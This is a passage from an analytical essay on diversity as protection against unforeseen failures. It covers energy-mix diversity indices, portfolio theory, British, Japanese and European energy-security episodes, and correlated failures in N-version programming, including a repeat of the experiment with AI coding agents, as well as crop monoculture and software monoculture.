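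As the weight on diversity ($\delta$) increased, the experts' portfolios became more alike in their shares of renewables. Yoshizawa and colleagues take this as some empirical support for the idea that diversity can reconcile people with opposing views. But the formula would produce much of this convergence whatever the experts thought. Suppose one person scores nuclear power 0.9 and wind 0.6, and another does the reverse. At a $\delta$ of 0.3, the formula gives the first person only nuclear power and the second only wind. At a $\delta$ of 3, it gives the first 55 per cent nuclear power and the second 45 per cent. Neither person has changed their mind about either technology, and someone who opposes nuclear power on principle would reject both mixes.

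The most important finding is that experts typically differed more from one another than one expert's portfolios moved under large changes to the inputs. Yoshizawa and colleagues tested such changes on the British economist's inputs. Giving coal with carbon capture its most pessimistic score removed it from every mix. Dividing the weight on cost by about three made it dominant where performance mattered most, while multiplying the weight by three made gas dominant there instead. If the finding is right, a study that refines a single set of assumptions misses most of the disagreement, and a government should worry more about which experts it consults than about refining one expert's assumptions.

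The evidence for this is thin. The published tests cover one expert in detail, though Yoshizawa and colleagues report that the general pattern held for others. They give no single measure of the distance between two portfolios. They chose the nine people partly to represent different views, which would tend to exaggerate the disagreement among experts at large, and they stress that the sample is much too small for statistical conclusions about the two countries. Nobody repeated an interview to check whether a person would give the same answers later, so some of the variation between people could be noise.

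### Mean-variance analysis

Investors choosing between shares face a similar trade-off, and many use mean-variance portfolio theory, which Harry Markowitz developed in the 1950s. Shimon Awerbuch, a financial economist at the University of Sussex, helped bring the theory into electricity planning. He and Spencer Yang set out the method in the European Investment Bank's *An efficient, sustainable and secure supply of energy for Europe* (2007). They argue that planners should judge each technology by what it adds to the cost and risk of the whole system, rather than by its stand-alone cost.

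For two technologies with shares $X_1$ and $X_2$, the expected cost is the average of their costs, weighted by share. The risk is the standard deviation of year-to-year changes in cost:

$$\sigma_p = \sqrt{X_1^2\sigma_1^2 + X_2^2\sigma_2^2 + 2X_1X_2\,\rho_{12}\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the risks of the separate technologies. The correlation $\rho_{12}$ is 1 if their costs move in step and 0 if they are unrelated. The method finds the cheapest mix at each level of risk, and these mixes form the "efficient frontier".

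Awerbuch and Yang illustrate this with a technology resembling solar panels, which costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour with a risk of 8 per cent, and one resembling gas, which costs 5.5 cents with a risk of 12 per cent. The costs are uncorrelated. Replacing a tenth of the solar power with gas lowers the risk to 7.3 per cent, even though gas is the riskier technology, and it lowers the cost as well. The formula gives the lowest risk, 6.7 per cent, at 69 per cent solar and 31 per cent gas. (The chart in the paper puts the lowest risk at about 4 per cent, with 60 per cent gas, but that does not follow from these inputs.)

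The benefit of diversifying depends heavily on the correlation. If the correlation were 0.5 instead of zero, the safest mix would be 86 per cent solar, with a risk of 7.9 per cent, and diversifying would hardly reduce the risk.

Awerbuch and Yang applied the method to the electricity mix that the European Union expected to have in 2020. They found mixes that were cheaper, less risky and lower in carbon emissions, generally with more wind and nuclear power. Fossil fuel prices tend to rise and fall together, whereas wind and nuclear costs are largely independent of them. A technology can therefore be worth including even if it costs more on its own. This was a useful correction to planning by lowest cost, and it gives a reason for diversity that does not depend on ignorance.

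The method works best when past data predict the future well. Roques, Hiroux and Saguan (2009), in *Optimal Wind Power Deployment in Europe*, used production records from five countries to find combinations of wind farms whose total output would vary least. Weather patterns recur, so old records are useful for estimating how often the wind drops in Spain and Denmark at once.

Prices are less dependable. Adams and Jamasb's *Optimal Power Generation Portfolios with Renewables* found that coal plants raised risk and reduced returns in the United Kingdom, but its data covered only 2009 to 2013. INET Oxford's *Portfolio analysis for planning a sustainable energy future* uses past rates of technological progress instead, but the problem has so many locally optimal solutions that the researchers could explore only parts of it.

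The results also depend on whose risk one measures. According to *Fuel mix diversification incentives in liberalized electricity markets*, electricity prices in most European markets tend to follow gas prices. When gas becomes expensive, a gas plant's revenue therefore rises too, which partly protects its owner and can make a portfolio dominated by gas look safe. Customers don't have this protection, so a private company and a government could use the same method on the same data and reach opposite conclusions about diversity.

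Some of these weaknesses have technical remedies. Costa, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017) used a more conservative version of the method for planners who are unsure of its parameters. This deals with uncertainty about listed quantities, but not with failures nobody has thought of, because the method has no parameter for them. Awerbuch and Yang treat a technology with fixed costs and no fuel as almost free of risk. A hidden defect common to every turbine would not show up in their calculation, because the cost records would look steady until the turbines stopped.

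### How much to pay

Like Stirling's method, mean-variance analysis leaves the central trade-off open. The efficient frontier shows the cheapest mix at each level of risk, but someone still has to decide which level to accept. The analysis may look more objective than Stirling's method because it uses data rather than judgement to measure the differences between options.

The two methods are in fact close relatives. If every technology has the same risk $\sigma$, and one defines the difference between two technologies as $d_{ij} = 1 - \rho_{ij}$, the formula for risk becomes

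$$\sigma_p^2 = \sigma^2(1 - 2D)$$

Lowering the variance is then the same as raising $D$. If a planner would give up $\lambda$ units of performance to reduce the variance by one unit, the matching value of $\delta$ is $2\lambda\sigma^2$, which depends on both how much the planner dislikes fluctuations and how large they are. The planner can estimate $\sigma$ for fuel prices from records, but unforeseen failures have no records, so their $\delta$ is entirely a judgement.

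The UK–Japan pilot gives little help with that judgement, because its published results show a range of mixes for each expert but no preferred value of $\delta$. As a reference point, the charts mark the $\delta$ at which performance and diversity contribute equally to the total value. That $\delta$ depends on where the scoring scale starts, so it is not a neutral reference. In the two-option example, the better option gets 55 per cent of the mix at the equal point. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores raises that share to 62 per cent, although it changes neither the options nor the best mix at any given $\delta$.

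A planner can get further by working backwards. Suppose there is a chance $q$ that an unknown flaw appears in one of the technologies in use, and that each technology's chance of having it is proportional to its share of supply. Suppose too that losing the entire supply would be as bad as losing $L$ units of performance, with smaller losses in proportion. As in the earlier example of spreading flaws, the average share of supply that survives when a flaw appears is $2D$. Diversity is then worth $2qLD$, so $\delta = 2qL$.

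If $L$ is 10, the weaker option in the two-option example is worth including once $q$ exceeds 1.5 per cent. A planner who chooses the 65 per cent mix, which needs a $\delta$ of 1, is acting as if $q$ were 5 per cent. Someone who shares Dominic Roser's view of subjective probabilities could fill in $q$ and calculate the answer. Stirling would object to the number, and it should not be mistaken for an estimate, but it is still a good way to check a decision. A minister who thinks 5 per cent is far too high a chance of an unknown flaw is giving up too much performance for that mix, unless diversity has other benefits or a blackout does more than proportional harm.

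The calculation also assumes that $d$ is known. If half the unknown flaws in one technology also affected the other, the 65 per cent mix would save an average of 23 per cent of the supply instead of the 46 per cent the planner expected, and the loss of performance would be the same.

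## Diversity in energy security policy

British governments paid for diversity in electricity supply long before anyone had a formula for measuring it. In the 1980s coal supplied most of Britain's electricity, and ministers argued that new nuclear stations would make the country less vulnerable to miners' strikes. When the government privatized the electricity industry in 1990, it required the new regional suppliers to buy some non-fossil power. A levy on electricity bills covered the extra cost, and most of the money went to existing nuclear stations.

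The threat was real. *Diversity and Security in UK Electricity Generation*, a 2005 working paper by Grubb, Butler and Sinden, attributes Britain's major energy interruptions over the previous three decades to miners' strikes, domestic fuel blockades and occasional power cuts, not foreign suppliers. But dependence on coal was only a reason to use less coal, which gas, wind or imported electricity would also have achieved. The argument for diversity did not show why nuclear power deserved the money. Stirling made this complaint in 1994, arguing that the idea of diversity was vulnerable to special pleading as long as nobody had defined it. He used the Shannon index to estimate how much the government was implicitly willing to pay for diversity. In principle, wind farms could then have claimed the same payment for the same contribution.

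Rachel Western published a reply in the same journal in January 1995, while the government was reviewing its nuclear policy. Diversity had been an argument for subsidizing reactors a few years earlier, but the review rejected it. Earl Ferrers told the House of Lords that June that the review had found no compelling reason to think the market would fail to provide enough diversity, so there was no case for public support of new nuclear stations on those grounds (Hansard, 1995).

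At the time, the market seemed to be increasing diversity, as companies built gas-fired power stations that displaced coal and made the electricity mix more even. But investors had no reason to stop building them once the mix was even. In Britain's primary energy supply as a whole, diversity rose in the early 1990s as gas replaced coal, then declined later in the decade as gas became dominant.

Grubb and colleagues give several reasons why a market might provide too little diversity. Customers benefit from a secure system whether or not they pay for it. Investors in a plant that makes money only in a crisis have to trust the government to let prices rise when one comes. And companies often prefer to copy their competitors, because a shared mistake does less damage to any one firm's competitive position.

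### The official index and its categories

For years the UK government tracked diversity with the Shannon index. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *UK Energy Sector Indicators 2015* sorts electricity into coal, oil, natural gas, nuclear, hydro and "other", which combines wind and other renewables with imported electricity and waste gases from steelmaking. On this measure, diversity reached its highest recorded level in 2014.

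The index had also risen briefly in 1984, during a miners' strike, because power stations were burning more oil and less coal. An index of the fuels in use can improve when a crisis cuts off the dominant one. Much of Britain's protection that year came from oil-fired plants that had been idle, and idle plants add nothing to the index until they run.

Yoshizawa and colleagues criticized the official indicator for its sensitivity to categories, the same weakness that let relabelled wind farms raise the Shannon index. In general, splitting a category with share $p$ into $k$ equal parts raises the index by

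$$p\ln k$$

Renewables supplied 50.4 per cent of British electricity in 2024, according to DUKES (2025), the government's annual digest of energy statistics. Nearly all of that would count as "other" under the old scheme. Dividing a category that holds half the supply into three equal parts adds 0.55 to the index, as much as moving from two equal sources to about three and a half. The government has since discontinued DECC's *UK Energy Sector Indicators*, so officials no longer have to decide how to divide the "other" category.

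### Does cutting carbon increase diversity?

Grubb, Butler and Twomey (2006) used the index to examine whether cutting carbon emissions would make British electricity less secure. They compared three official projections of the fuel mix from 2000 to 2050, each with and without a 60 per cent cut in carbon dioxide. The projections differed in economic growth and concern for the environment.

Diversity fell in all three projections without the cut, because gas came to dominate. The cut made diversity substantially higher by 2050, as nuclear power and several renewable sources replaced gas. A 45 per cent cut raised diversity almost as much, because the stricter target mainly replaced ordinary gas plants with ones that capture their carbon but use the same fuel.

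The improvement in diversity was not steady. With a 45 per cent cut, two of the three projections became markedly less diverse between 2020 and 2030, because gas replaced coal and nuclear power before enough renewables were ready. A country moving towards a diverse system can therefore be more exposed for a decade than it was at the start.

The size of the benefit also depends on how energy sources are categorised. When Grubb and colleagues counted pipeline gas and liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship, as separate sources, the advantage of the low-carbon mixes became much smaller. This is because splitting gas into two equal categories adds 0.49 to the score of a system that is 70 per cent gas, but only 0.14 to the score of one that is 20 per cent gas.

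They also tested scenarios from other organizations, where the scores depend even more on how fuels are categorized. The Tyndall Centre, a climate research group, put all fossil fuels into one category, which gave Britain a score of only 0.75 for 1998. Its low-carbon scenarios for 2050 scored between 1.6 and 1.9. Fossil fuels supplied about 70 per cent of the electricity in 1998, so if half of that was coal and half was gas, counting them separately would have raised the 1998 score to about 1.2. A large part of the apparent improvement therefore comes from grouping the fossil fuels together. The Institute for Public Policy Research instead grouped all renewables together, yet its business-as-usual scenario still had the lowest score, at 1.02 against 1.42 or more for the others.

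So the direction of the result holds up well, at least when the alternative is a system dominated by gas. Grubb and colleagues accept that carbon limits could reduce diversity in other circumstances, but they offer a more general reason to expect an increase. Good sites for any one renewable source run out, and extra wind power is worth less when there is already a lot of it, so planners who rely on renewables tend to use several kinds.

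The study counted all British wind as one source because the weather links the output of different wind farms. Wind speeds at sites 300 kilometres apart had an average correlation above 0.5, falling to about 0.3 at 600 kilometres. In about 15 to 20 years of records, there was no hour when the whole country was calm, but turbines also produce very little in light winds. The study estimated that getting 20 per cent of electricity from wind would require about 4 gigawatts of extra backup. It called for more research on shares above 30 per cent, a level Britain is now close to.

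Grubb and colleagues also suggested a way to pay for diversity without choosing a technology. Electricity from each source would carry a charge per kilowatt-hour proportional to the square of that source's share of national supply. The rate for a source with 50 per cent of the market would be four times the rate for one with 25 per cent, and its total charge would be eight times as large because it also sells twice as much. The charge would discourage dependence on one or two sources, though Grubb and colleagues doubted it would help immature technologies much.

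It would also give energy companies a financial stake in how sources are classified. If gas companies persuaded officials to treat pipeline gas and LNG as two equal sources, each would be charged a quarter of the previous rate. Stirling's worry about special pleading would then apply to the definition of a source instead of diversity.

### Japan after March 2011

A power system can be diverse in its fuels, the countries and companies that supply them, the routes they travel, or the technologies that turn them into electricity. Each kind of diversity protects against different failures, and Japan had much more of some kinds than others.

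Japan's Energy Policy Basic Plan of 2002 called for diversified sources of supply. By 2010 the country had 54 nuclear reactors, which produced a little over a quarter of its electricity. Gas and coal supplied most of the rest. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Most reactors elsewhere were undamaged, but each had to stop periodically for inspection, and after the accident the authorities did not let them restart. The last one shut down in May 2012. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, and then Japan had no nuclear power for almost two years.

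Power companies made up most of the loss by running their gas, oil and coal plants more. Fossil fuels rose from less than two-thirds of generation to almost nine-tenths, and LNG imports rose by about a quarter. The government estimated the extra fuel cost at about 3.6 trillion yen for the 2013 financial year, or roughly 28,000 yen per resident. Higher oil prices and a weaker yen account for some of that.

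Diversity of fuel helped, because it left almost three-quarters of the supply untouched. But replacing the missing quarter also required the companies to have spare plants and be able to buy more gas. Even so, the Tokyo region had rolling blackouts in March 2011, and large users had to cut their consumption that summer. Western Japan had spare power but could send only about a gigawatt east, because the two halves of the country run their grids at different frequencies. A national fuel index would not have shown this weakness in the connections between regions.

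Diversity among the reactors did very little to keep them running. Japan had two main reactor types, run by many companies at sites around the country, and some of the idle plants were hundreds of kilometres from the tsunami. But all the reactors operated under the same safety regime, and the public's loss of trust in it was enough to close them all.

It is hard to call the Fukushima Daiichi accident itself a case of ignorance, because engineers at Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the plant, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site. The closures that followed also had a smaller precedent in 2003, when the same company had to shut all 17 of its reactors after admitting that it had falsified inspection records. Perhaps nobody had planned for one company's accident to keep every other company's reactors shut for years, but the tsunami risk and the possibility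 of many reactors closing at once were both known.

### Europe's gas supply, 2021 to 2023

On 23 December 2021, nine weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the British government published a ranking of European countries by the security of their gas supply. Trotman and Mettrick (2021), in *Diversity and security of gas supply in Europe, 2020*, reported that Russian pipelines met 29 per cent of European demand and that four countries imported gas from nowhere else. Their diversity index weights each supplier's term in the Shannon formula by a score $b_i$ for its political stability:

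$$\sum_i -b_i\,x_i\ln x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the supplier's share of the country's gas. They then divide by a calculated maximum so that scores can be compared.

The weight $b_i$ reflects how likely people think it is that a government will fall to violence or unconstitutional means. It therefore did not measure the risk from Russia, whose government stayed in power and reduced the gas supply itself. The index also gives zero to any country with a single foreign supplier, whoever the supplier is. Latvia, which imported only from Russia, and Ireland, which imported from Britain, both scored zero in 2020.

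The table compares that ranking with the 2024 ranking in *Diversity of supply of natural gas in Europe, 2024* (Mahmood, 2025). Small changes in the index may mean little, since the maximum used to scale it can differ between years.

| | Diversity index, 2020 | Diversity index, 2024 | Demand, 2020 (billion m³) | Demand, 2024 (billion m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.48 | 0.67 | 93.5 | 78.1 |
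| United Kingdom | 0.71 | 0.40 | 75.6 | 62.4 |
| Italy | 0.55 | 0.71 | 71.5 | 62.2 |
| Czech Republic | 0.00 | 0.93 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Ireland | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Latvia | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Russia's share of Europe's gross gas supply fell from 24 per cent in 2021 to 9 per cent in 2024. At first, LNG replaced much of the Russian gas. LNG rose from 13 per cent of gross supply in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2022, and imports from the United States tripled (Wyatt 2023, *Diversity and security of gas supply in Europe, 2022*). The European Union bought 58 per cent more LNG in 2022 than in 2021, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Producers could not increase output that quickly, so Europe got many of these cargoes by outbidding buyers in Asia.

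Using less gas mattered at least as much in the longer run. The 36 countries in Trotman and Mettrick's table burned 541 billion cubic metres in 2020 and, by Mahmood's figures, about 447 billion in 2024. The difference is about 60 per cent of Russia's pipeline deliveries in 2020. Some of this was deliberate saving, but Slee-Lamb (2024), in *Diversity of supply of natural gas in Europe, 2023*, also credits warm weather and high prices. The war also reduced demand in Ukraine.

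The wholesale price of gas reached about €340 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2022, according to the Financial Times' *The Lex Newsletter*, before falling by more than 90 per cent over the following year. At the peak price, a power station that converted half the energy in its gas into electricity would have paid about €680 for the gas used to generate each megawatt-hour it sold.

Britain paid these prices too, although it ranked third in Europe for security of supply in 2020 and bought little Russian gas. In *Natural gas and the Energy Trilemma*, a report for the Henry Jackson Society think tank, Ivanov (2023) blames the structure of Britain's energy system for how badly the crisis hit. Having several suppliers protects a country from running out of gas, but much less from high prices, because the suppliers sell into the same market and a shortage anywhere in Europe raises the price for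 everybody. Protecting against high prices requires using other fuels or needing less fuel overall.

The diversity of a country's gas import routes determined how quickly it could change suppliers. A pipeline ties the buyer to the supplier at the other end, while an LNG terminal can take a cargo from any exporter. Lithuania opened a terminal in 2014, paid for it through years when Russian gas was readily available, and stopped importing Russian gas within weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Germany had no terminal until December 2022. Britain had three and used them to pass gas on to its neighbours. Technological diversity helped Europe less than it might have, because corrosion problems closed much of France's standardized reactor fleet in 2022.

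The crisis was a case of uncertainty, so it is not good evidence about ignorance. Russia had cut off gas to Ukraine in 2006 and 2009, officials were publishing figures on dependence just before the invasion, and people disagreed about how likely a large cut was. The crisis does show that alternative routes and fuels are very useful when a known threat materializes. They would have been just as useful if the pipelines had closed for a reason nobody had considered, but a government preparing for an embargo has the advantage of knowing which supplier to diversify away from.

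### From fuels to equipment

In December 2025 the European Union's governments and parliament agreed to end imports of Russian gas by the autumn of 2027. Removing a large supplier can leave a country more dependent on those that remain. The United States provided 68 per cent of Britain's liquefied natural gas in 2024, and Norway provided 43 per cent of Britain's total gas supply. Britain's diversity score fell from 0.46 to 0.40 in a year, although it bought from the same number of countries.

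Fossil fuels fell to 31.8 per cent of British electricity generation in 2024, the year the last coal plant closed. DUKES (2026) reports that nuclear output fell by 11 per cent in 2025 to a record low because of continued outages, while wind, solar and hydro output rose to a record high. The shift from fossil fuels to renewables reduces Britain's exposure to gas prices but increases its exposure to the weather.

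It also shifts the concern about imports from fuel to equipment. Lekavičius, Balsiūnaitė and colleagues measure how concentrated the European Union's imports of both were from 2013 to 2023. China makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and about three-quarters of its battery cells. In 2025 the International Energy Agency found that China was the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent. The European Union's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 sets a target that by 2030 no single outside country should supply more than 65 per cent of the Union's needs for any strategic raw material. This limit is loose, since a mineral with one supplier at 65 per cent and another at 35 per cent would meet it, with a Shannon score of 0.65.

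An embargo on equipment would cause harm more slowly than one on fuel. If gas deliveries stop, power stations can run short within weeks, whereas solar panels already on roofs keep working. An importing country would have time to find other suppliers, though it may have to build more slowly and pay more. This threat is well known, since China restricted exports of rare earth metals in 2010 and again in 2025.

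A limit on mineral imports would not reduce the risk of a hidden defect in the equipment. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which convert their current. A few manufacturers supply much of the inverter market, so a software fault in one popular model could disconnect panels and batteries across several countries at once.

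## Whether different designs fail independently

A grid operator worried about faulty inverters could buy them from three manufacturers instead of one. This would help only if the three products did not fail in the same circumstances. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause makes several systems fail. The cause may be a shared part, such as a software library, or a mistake that several designers made separately. Such a mistake is harder to find because nothing visible connects the designs.

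Software is well suited to studying whether designs fail independently, because researchers can have many people write the same program and count how often the versions fail together. Since the late 1970s, engineers have hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from one specification, a computer runs every version on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million.

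### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities, working separately, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read a set of radar reflections, check fifteen conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a program they had already tested heavily. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

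The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Different teaching does not seem to have prevented common faults, since every one in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities.

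Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but sometimes does when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, looked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities and they had rewritten it.

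Voting still helped. The average single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three gave a wrong majority on about 40. Given the programs' individual failure rates, the figure for groups of three would have been about 1 if they had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate with voting by a factor of about 40.

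Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years, arguing that the problem was too small, the testing too light and the student programmers' working methods too casual. They also cited their own later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, where the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The Los Angeles researchers had published no analysis of whether failures coincided. Their 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

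Knight and Leveson had the stronger case. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the Los Angeles one, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and one of Knight and Leveson's critics was on its team. But every experiment in the dispute used students, so professionals might make fewer shared mistakes, or more.

### Why separate teams fail together

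Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all the versions programmers might write that fail on input $x$. Two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

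$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the square of the average failure rate, which would be the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which cannot be negative. Failures are therefore independent only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. The average failure rate is $0.01 \times 0.5$, or 0.5 per cent. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025 per cent of inputs. They actually do so on $0.01 \times 0.5^2$, or 0.25 per cent, which is 100 times as often. When one version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other version has a 50 per cent chance of failing too.

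Adding versions can make failure more likely on hard inputs. If 60 per cent of versions fail on an input, a single version chosen at random has a 60 per cent chance of failing, and a majority vote of three has a 65 per cent chance. Voting reduces failures only on inputs that most versions handle correctly.

In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood extends the same reasoning to hardware whose chance of failure varies with its surroundings. If hot weather strains every pump in a power station, a backup pump is most likely to fail on the days when the main pump does.

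Nobody can use this formula to certify a new system, because estimating $\theta$ would require many versions. The alternative is to test the whole system. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), engineers need to see about 46,000 demands without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. For one in a million, they would need about 4.6 million. The usual standard for critical aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that no experiment can justify an assumption of independence at that level.

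### Forcing designs to differ

Separate teams may find the same inputs difficult because they approach the problem in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if managers require them to use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$, and the formula becomes

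$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the best theoretical argument for choosing very different designs rather than just several designs.

This condition is demanding, though. Suppose each method has its own 1 per cent of hard inputs, on which half the versions written that way fail. If the two sets of hard inputs do not overlap, two versions written by different methods never fail together. But if more than 1 per cent of one method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, the two versions fail together more often than independent versions would. The threshold is this low because independent versions would rarely fail together.

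Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether to use deliberately different versions of software. Airbus used them on the A320 and its successors. Boeing decided against them for the 777, because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch errors in the requirements, which every version would otherwise reproduce. As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to software design faults in a diverse system. They considered this weak evidence that diversity helped, since the individual versions may have been good enough alone.

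### Forty-eight programs by AI agents

Cost has also limited the use of N-version programming, since writing three versions costs about three times as much as writing one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code, notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, took advantage of this to repeat the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. They ran 23 language models through five coding tools, and had each model work from the original specification in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

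On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using a different language or tool did not reliably reduce shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

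One geometrical mistake explains most of this. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. That circle can be much larger than the smallest one that contains them, for example when the points lie almost in a line. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a mistake in the programmers' geometry.

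They also report that voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and that 68 per cent of all possible groups never failed. Their published counts make it possible to see where the improvement came from. The counts match a pattern in which 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others shared ten further failures. The averages then break down as follows:

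| Failures per million inputs | Single program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 inputs that defeated 18 programs | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | Less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

So voting almost eliminated the failures that few programs had in common but reduced the widely shared ones by only a sixth. Most of the 230 came from a single very poor program, which the others outvoted. Ron and colleagues are right that groups of three were better on average, but the result is much less encouraging about shared mistakes, presumably including those that language models pick up from similar training data.

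Comparing the versions would have been more useful than letting them vote. On the 419 inputs, 18 programs disagreed with most of the others, which is enough for an engineer to see that something needs checking. Comparison reveals an error only if some versions get the answer right or get it wrong differently. When it does, a diverse set can be valuable before anyone puts it into service.

### When one survivor is enough

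Suppose three systems each fail 10 per cent of the time. The table compares three that always fail together with three that fail independently.

| | All three fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Always fail together | 10% | 10% |
| Fail independently | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The last two figures are $0.1^3$ and $1 - 0.9^3$. Independence makes disaster 100 times less likely when any one system can do the job, as with three backup generators that can each power a hospital. But if any one failure is a disaster, independence makes disaster almost three times as likely. For example, when a company stores copies of the same secret in three different databases, thieves need to find a flaw in only one of them.

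Knight and Leveson describe two separately written programs that controlled railway signals near Gothenburg, Sweden. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. A wrong green light therefore required both programs to make the same mistake, but a fault in either one could stop the trains. The railway accepted more delays in exchange for fewer collisions. This makes sense where stopping is safe, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop when its programs disagree.

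This distinction also affects how much a planner should pay for diversity. The earlier calculation of $\delta = 2qL$ assumed a fixed chance $q$ that a flaw appears somewhere in the system, however many technologies it contains. If each technology instead has its own 10 per cent chance of failing, the average loss is 10 per cent of supply whatever the mix. Diversification then makes small losses more frequent and total loss rarer, so it is worth paying for only if a large loss does more than proportional harm, as a national blackout probably would.

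### Corn blight in 1970

In 1970 American farmers planted many hybrids of corn, but about 85 per cent of the crop carried the same "Texas" cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Few people had thought of this shared component as a risk. Breeders liked it because it stopped plants from producing pollen, which spared seed companies the cost of removing tassels by hand. It also made the plants highly vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The disease destroyed about 15 per cent of the national crop, worth roughly $1 billion at the time, and some southern farmers lost most of their harvest.

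Comparing the hybrids by yield, height and ripening date would not have revealed this trait, but researchers in the Philippines had reported in the early 1960s that plants with this cytoplasm were unusually susceptible to the blight. Adding more hybrids with the same cytoplasm would not have helped.

Planting corn with several kinds of cytoplasm would have protected the food supply better, because a country can feed itself if most of its fields survive. More diseases might have been able to attack some part of the crop, but frequent small losses are much easier to absorb than rare large ones. Even in 1970 most of the vulnerable corn survived, partly because the weather in the north was cooler and drier. Seed companies then went back to ordinary cytoplasm and to removing tassels by hand, and the danger had largely passed within two years.

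### The software monoculture debate

In September 2003 Daniel Geer and six other security specialists applied the idea of monoculture to computers in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They warned that Microsoft's dominance left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks. The danger was already clear from worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, one of which, Slammer, had infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes that January. Geer and his colleagues wanted governments to treat diversity as a security matter and suggested that no operating system should run more than half the computers in a critical industry.

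A trade association that represented Microsoft's competitors published the report, which gave critics an easy reason to dismiss it. Geer lost his job at a security company that had Microsoft as a client, but neither fact affects whether the argument was right.

A better objection is that many attackers need only one way in. Using three operating systems makes it harder for a worm to shut down every computer in a company, but it makes it easier for a thief to steal a single password, particularly if the staff are too busy to keep all three systems up to date. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argued that a monoculture can be a sensible defence against attacks that exploit badly configured machines, since administrators have only one system to learn. For attacks on the software itself, they recommended automated diversity, which gives each copy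 of a program a different internal arrangement. An attack that depends on where something is stored in memory may then work on one copy and fail on another. But automated diversity does not protect against an error in the program's logic, because every copy still contains it.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The software expected 20 pieces of data and the update referred to a twenty-first, so the software read memory it should not have and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines alone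 cancelled about 7,000 flights.

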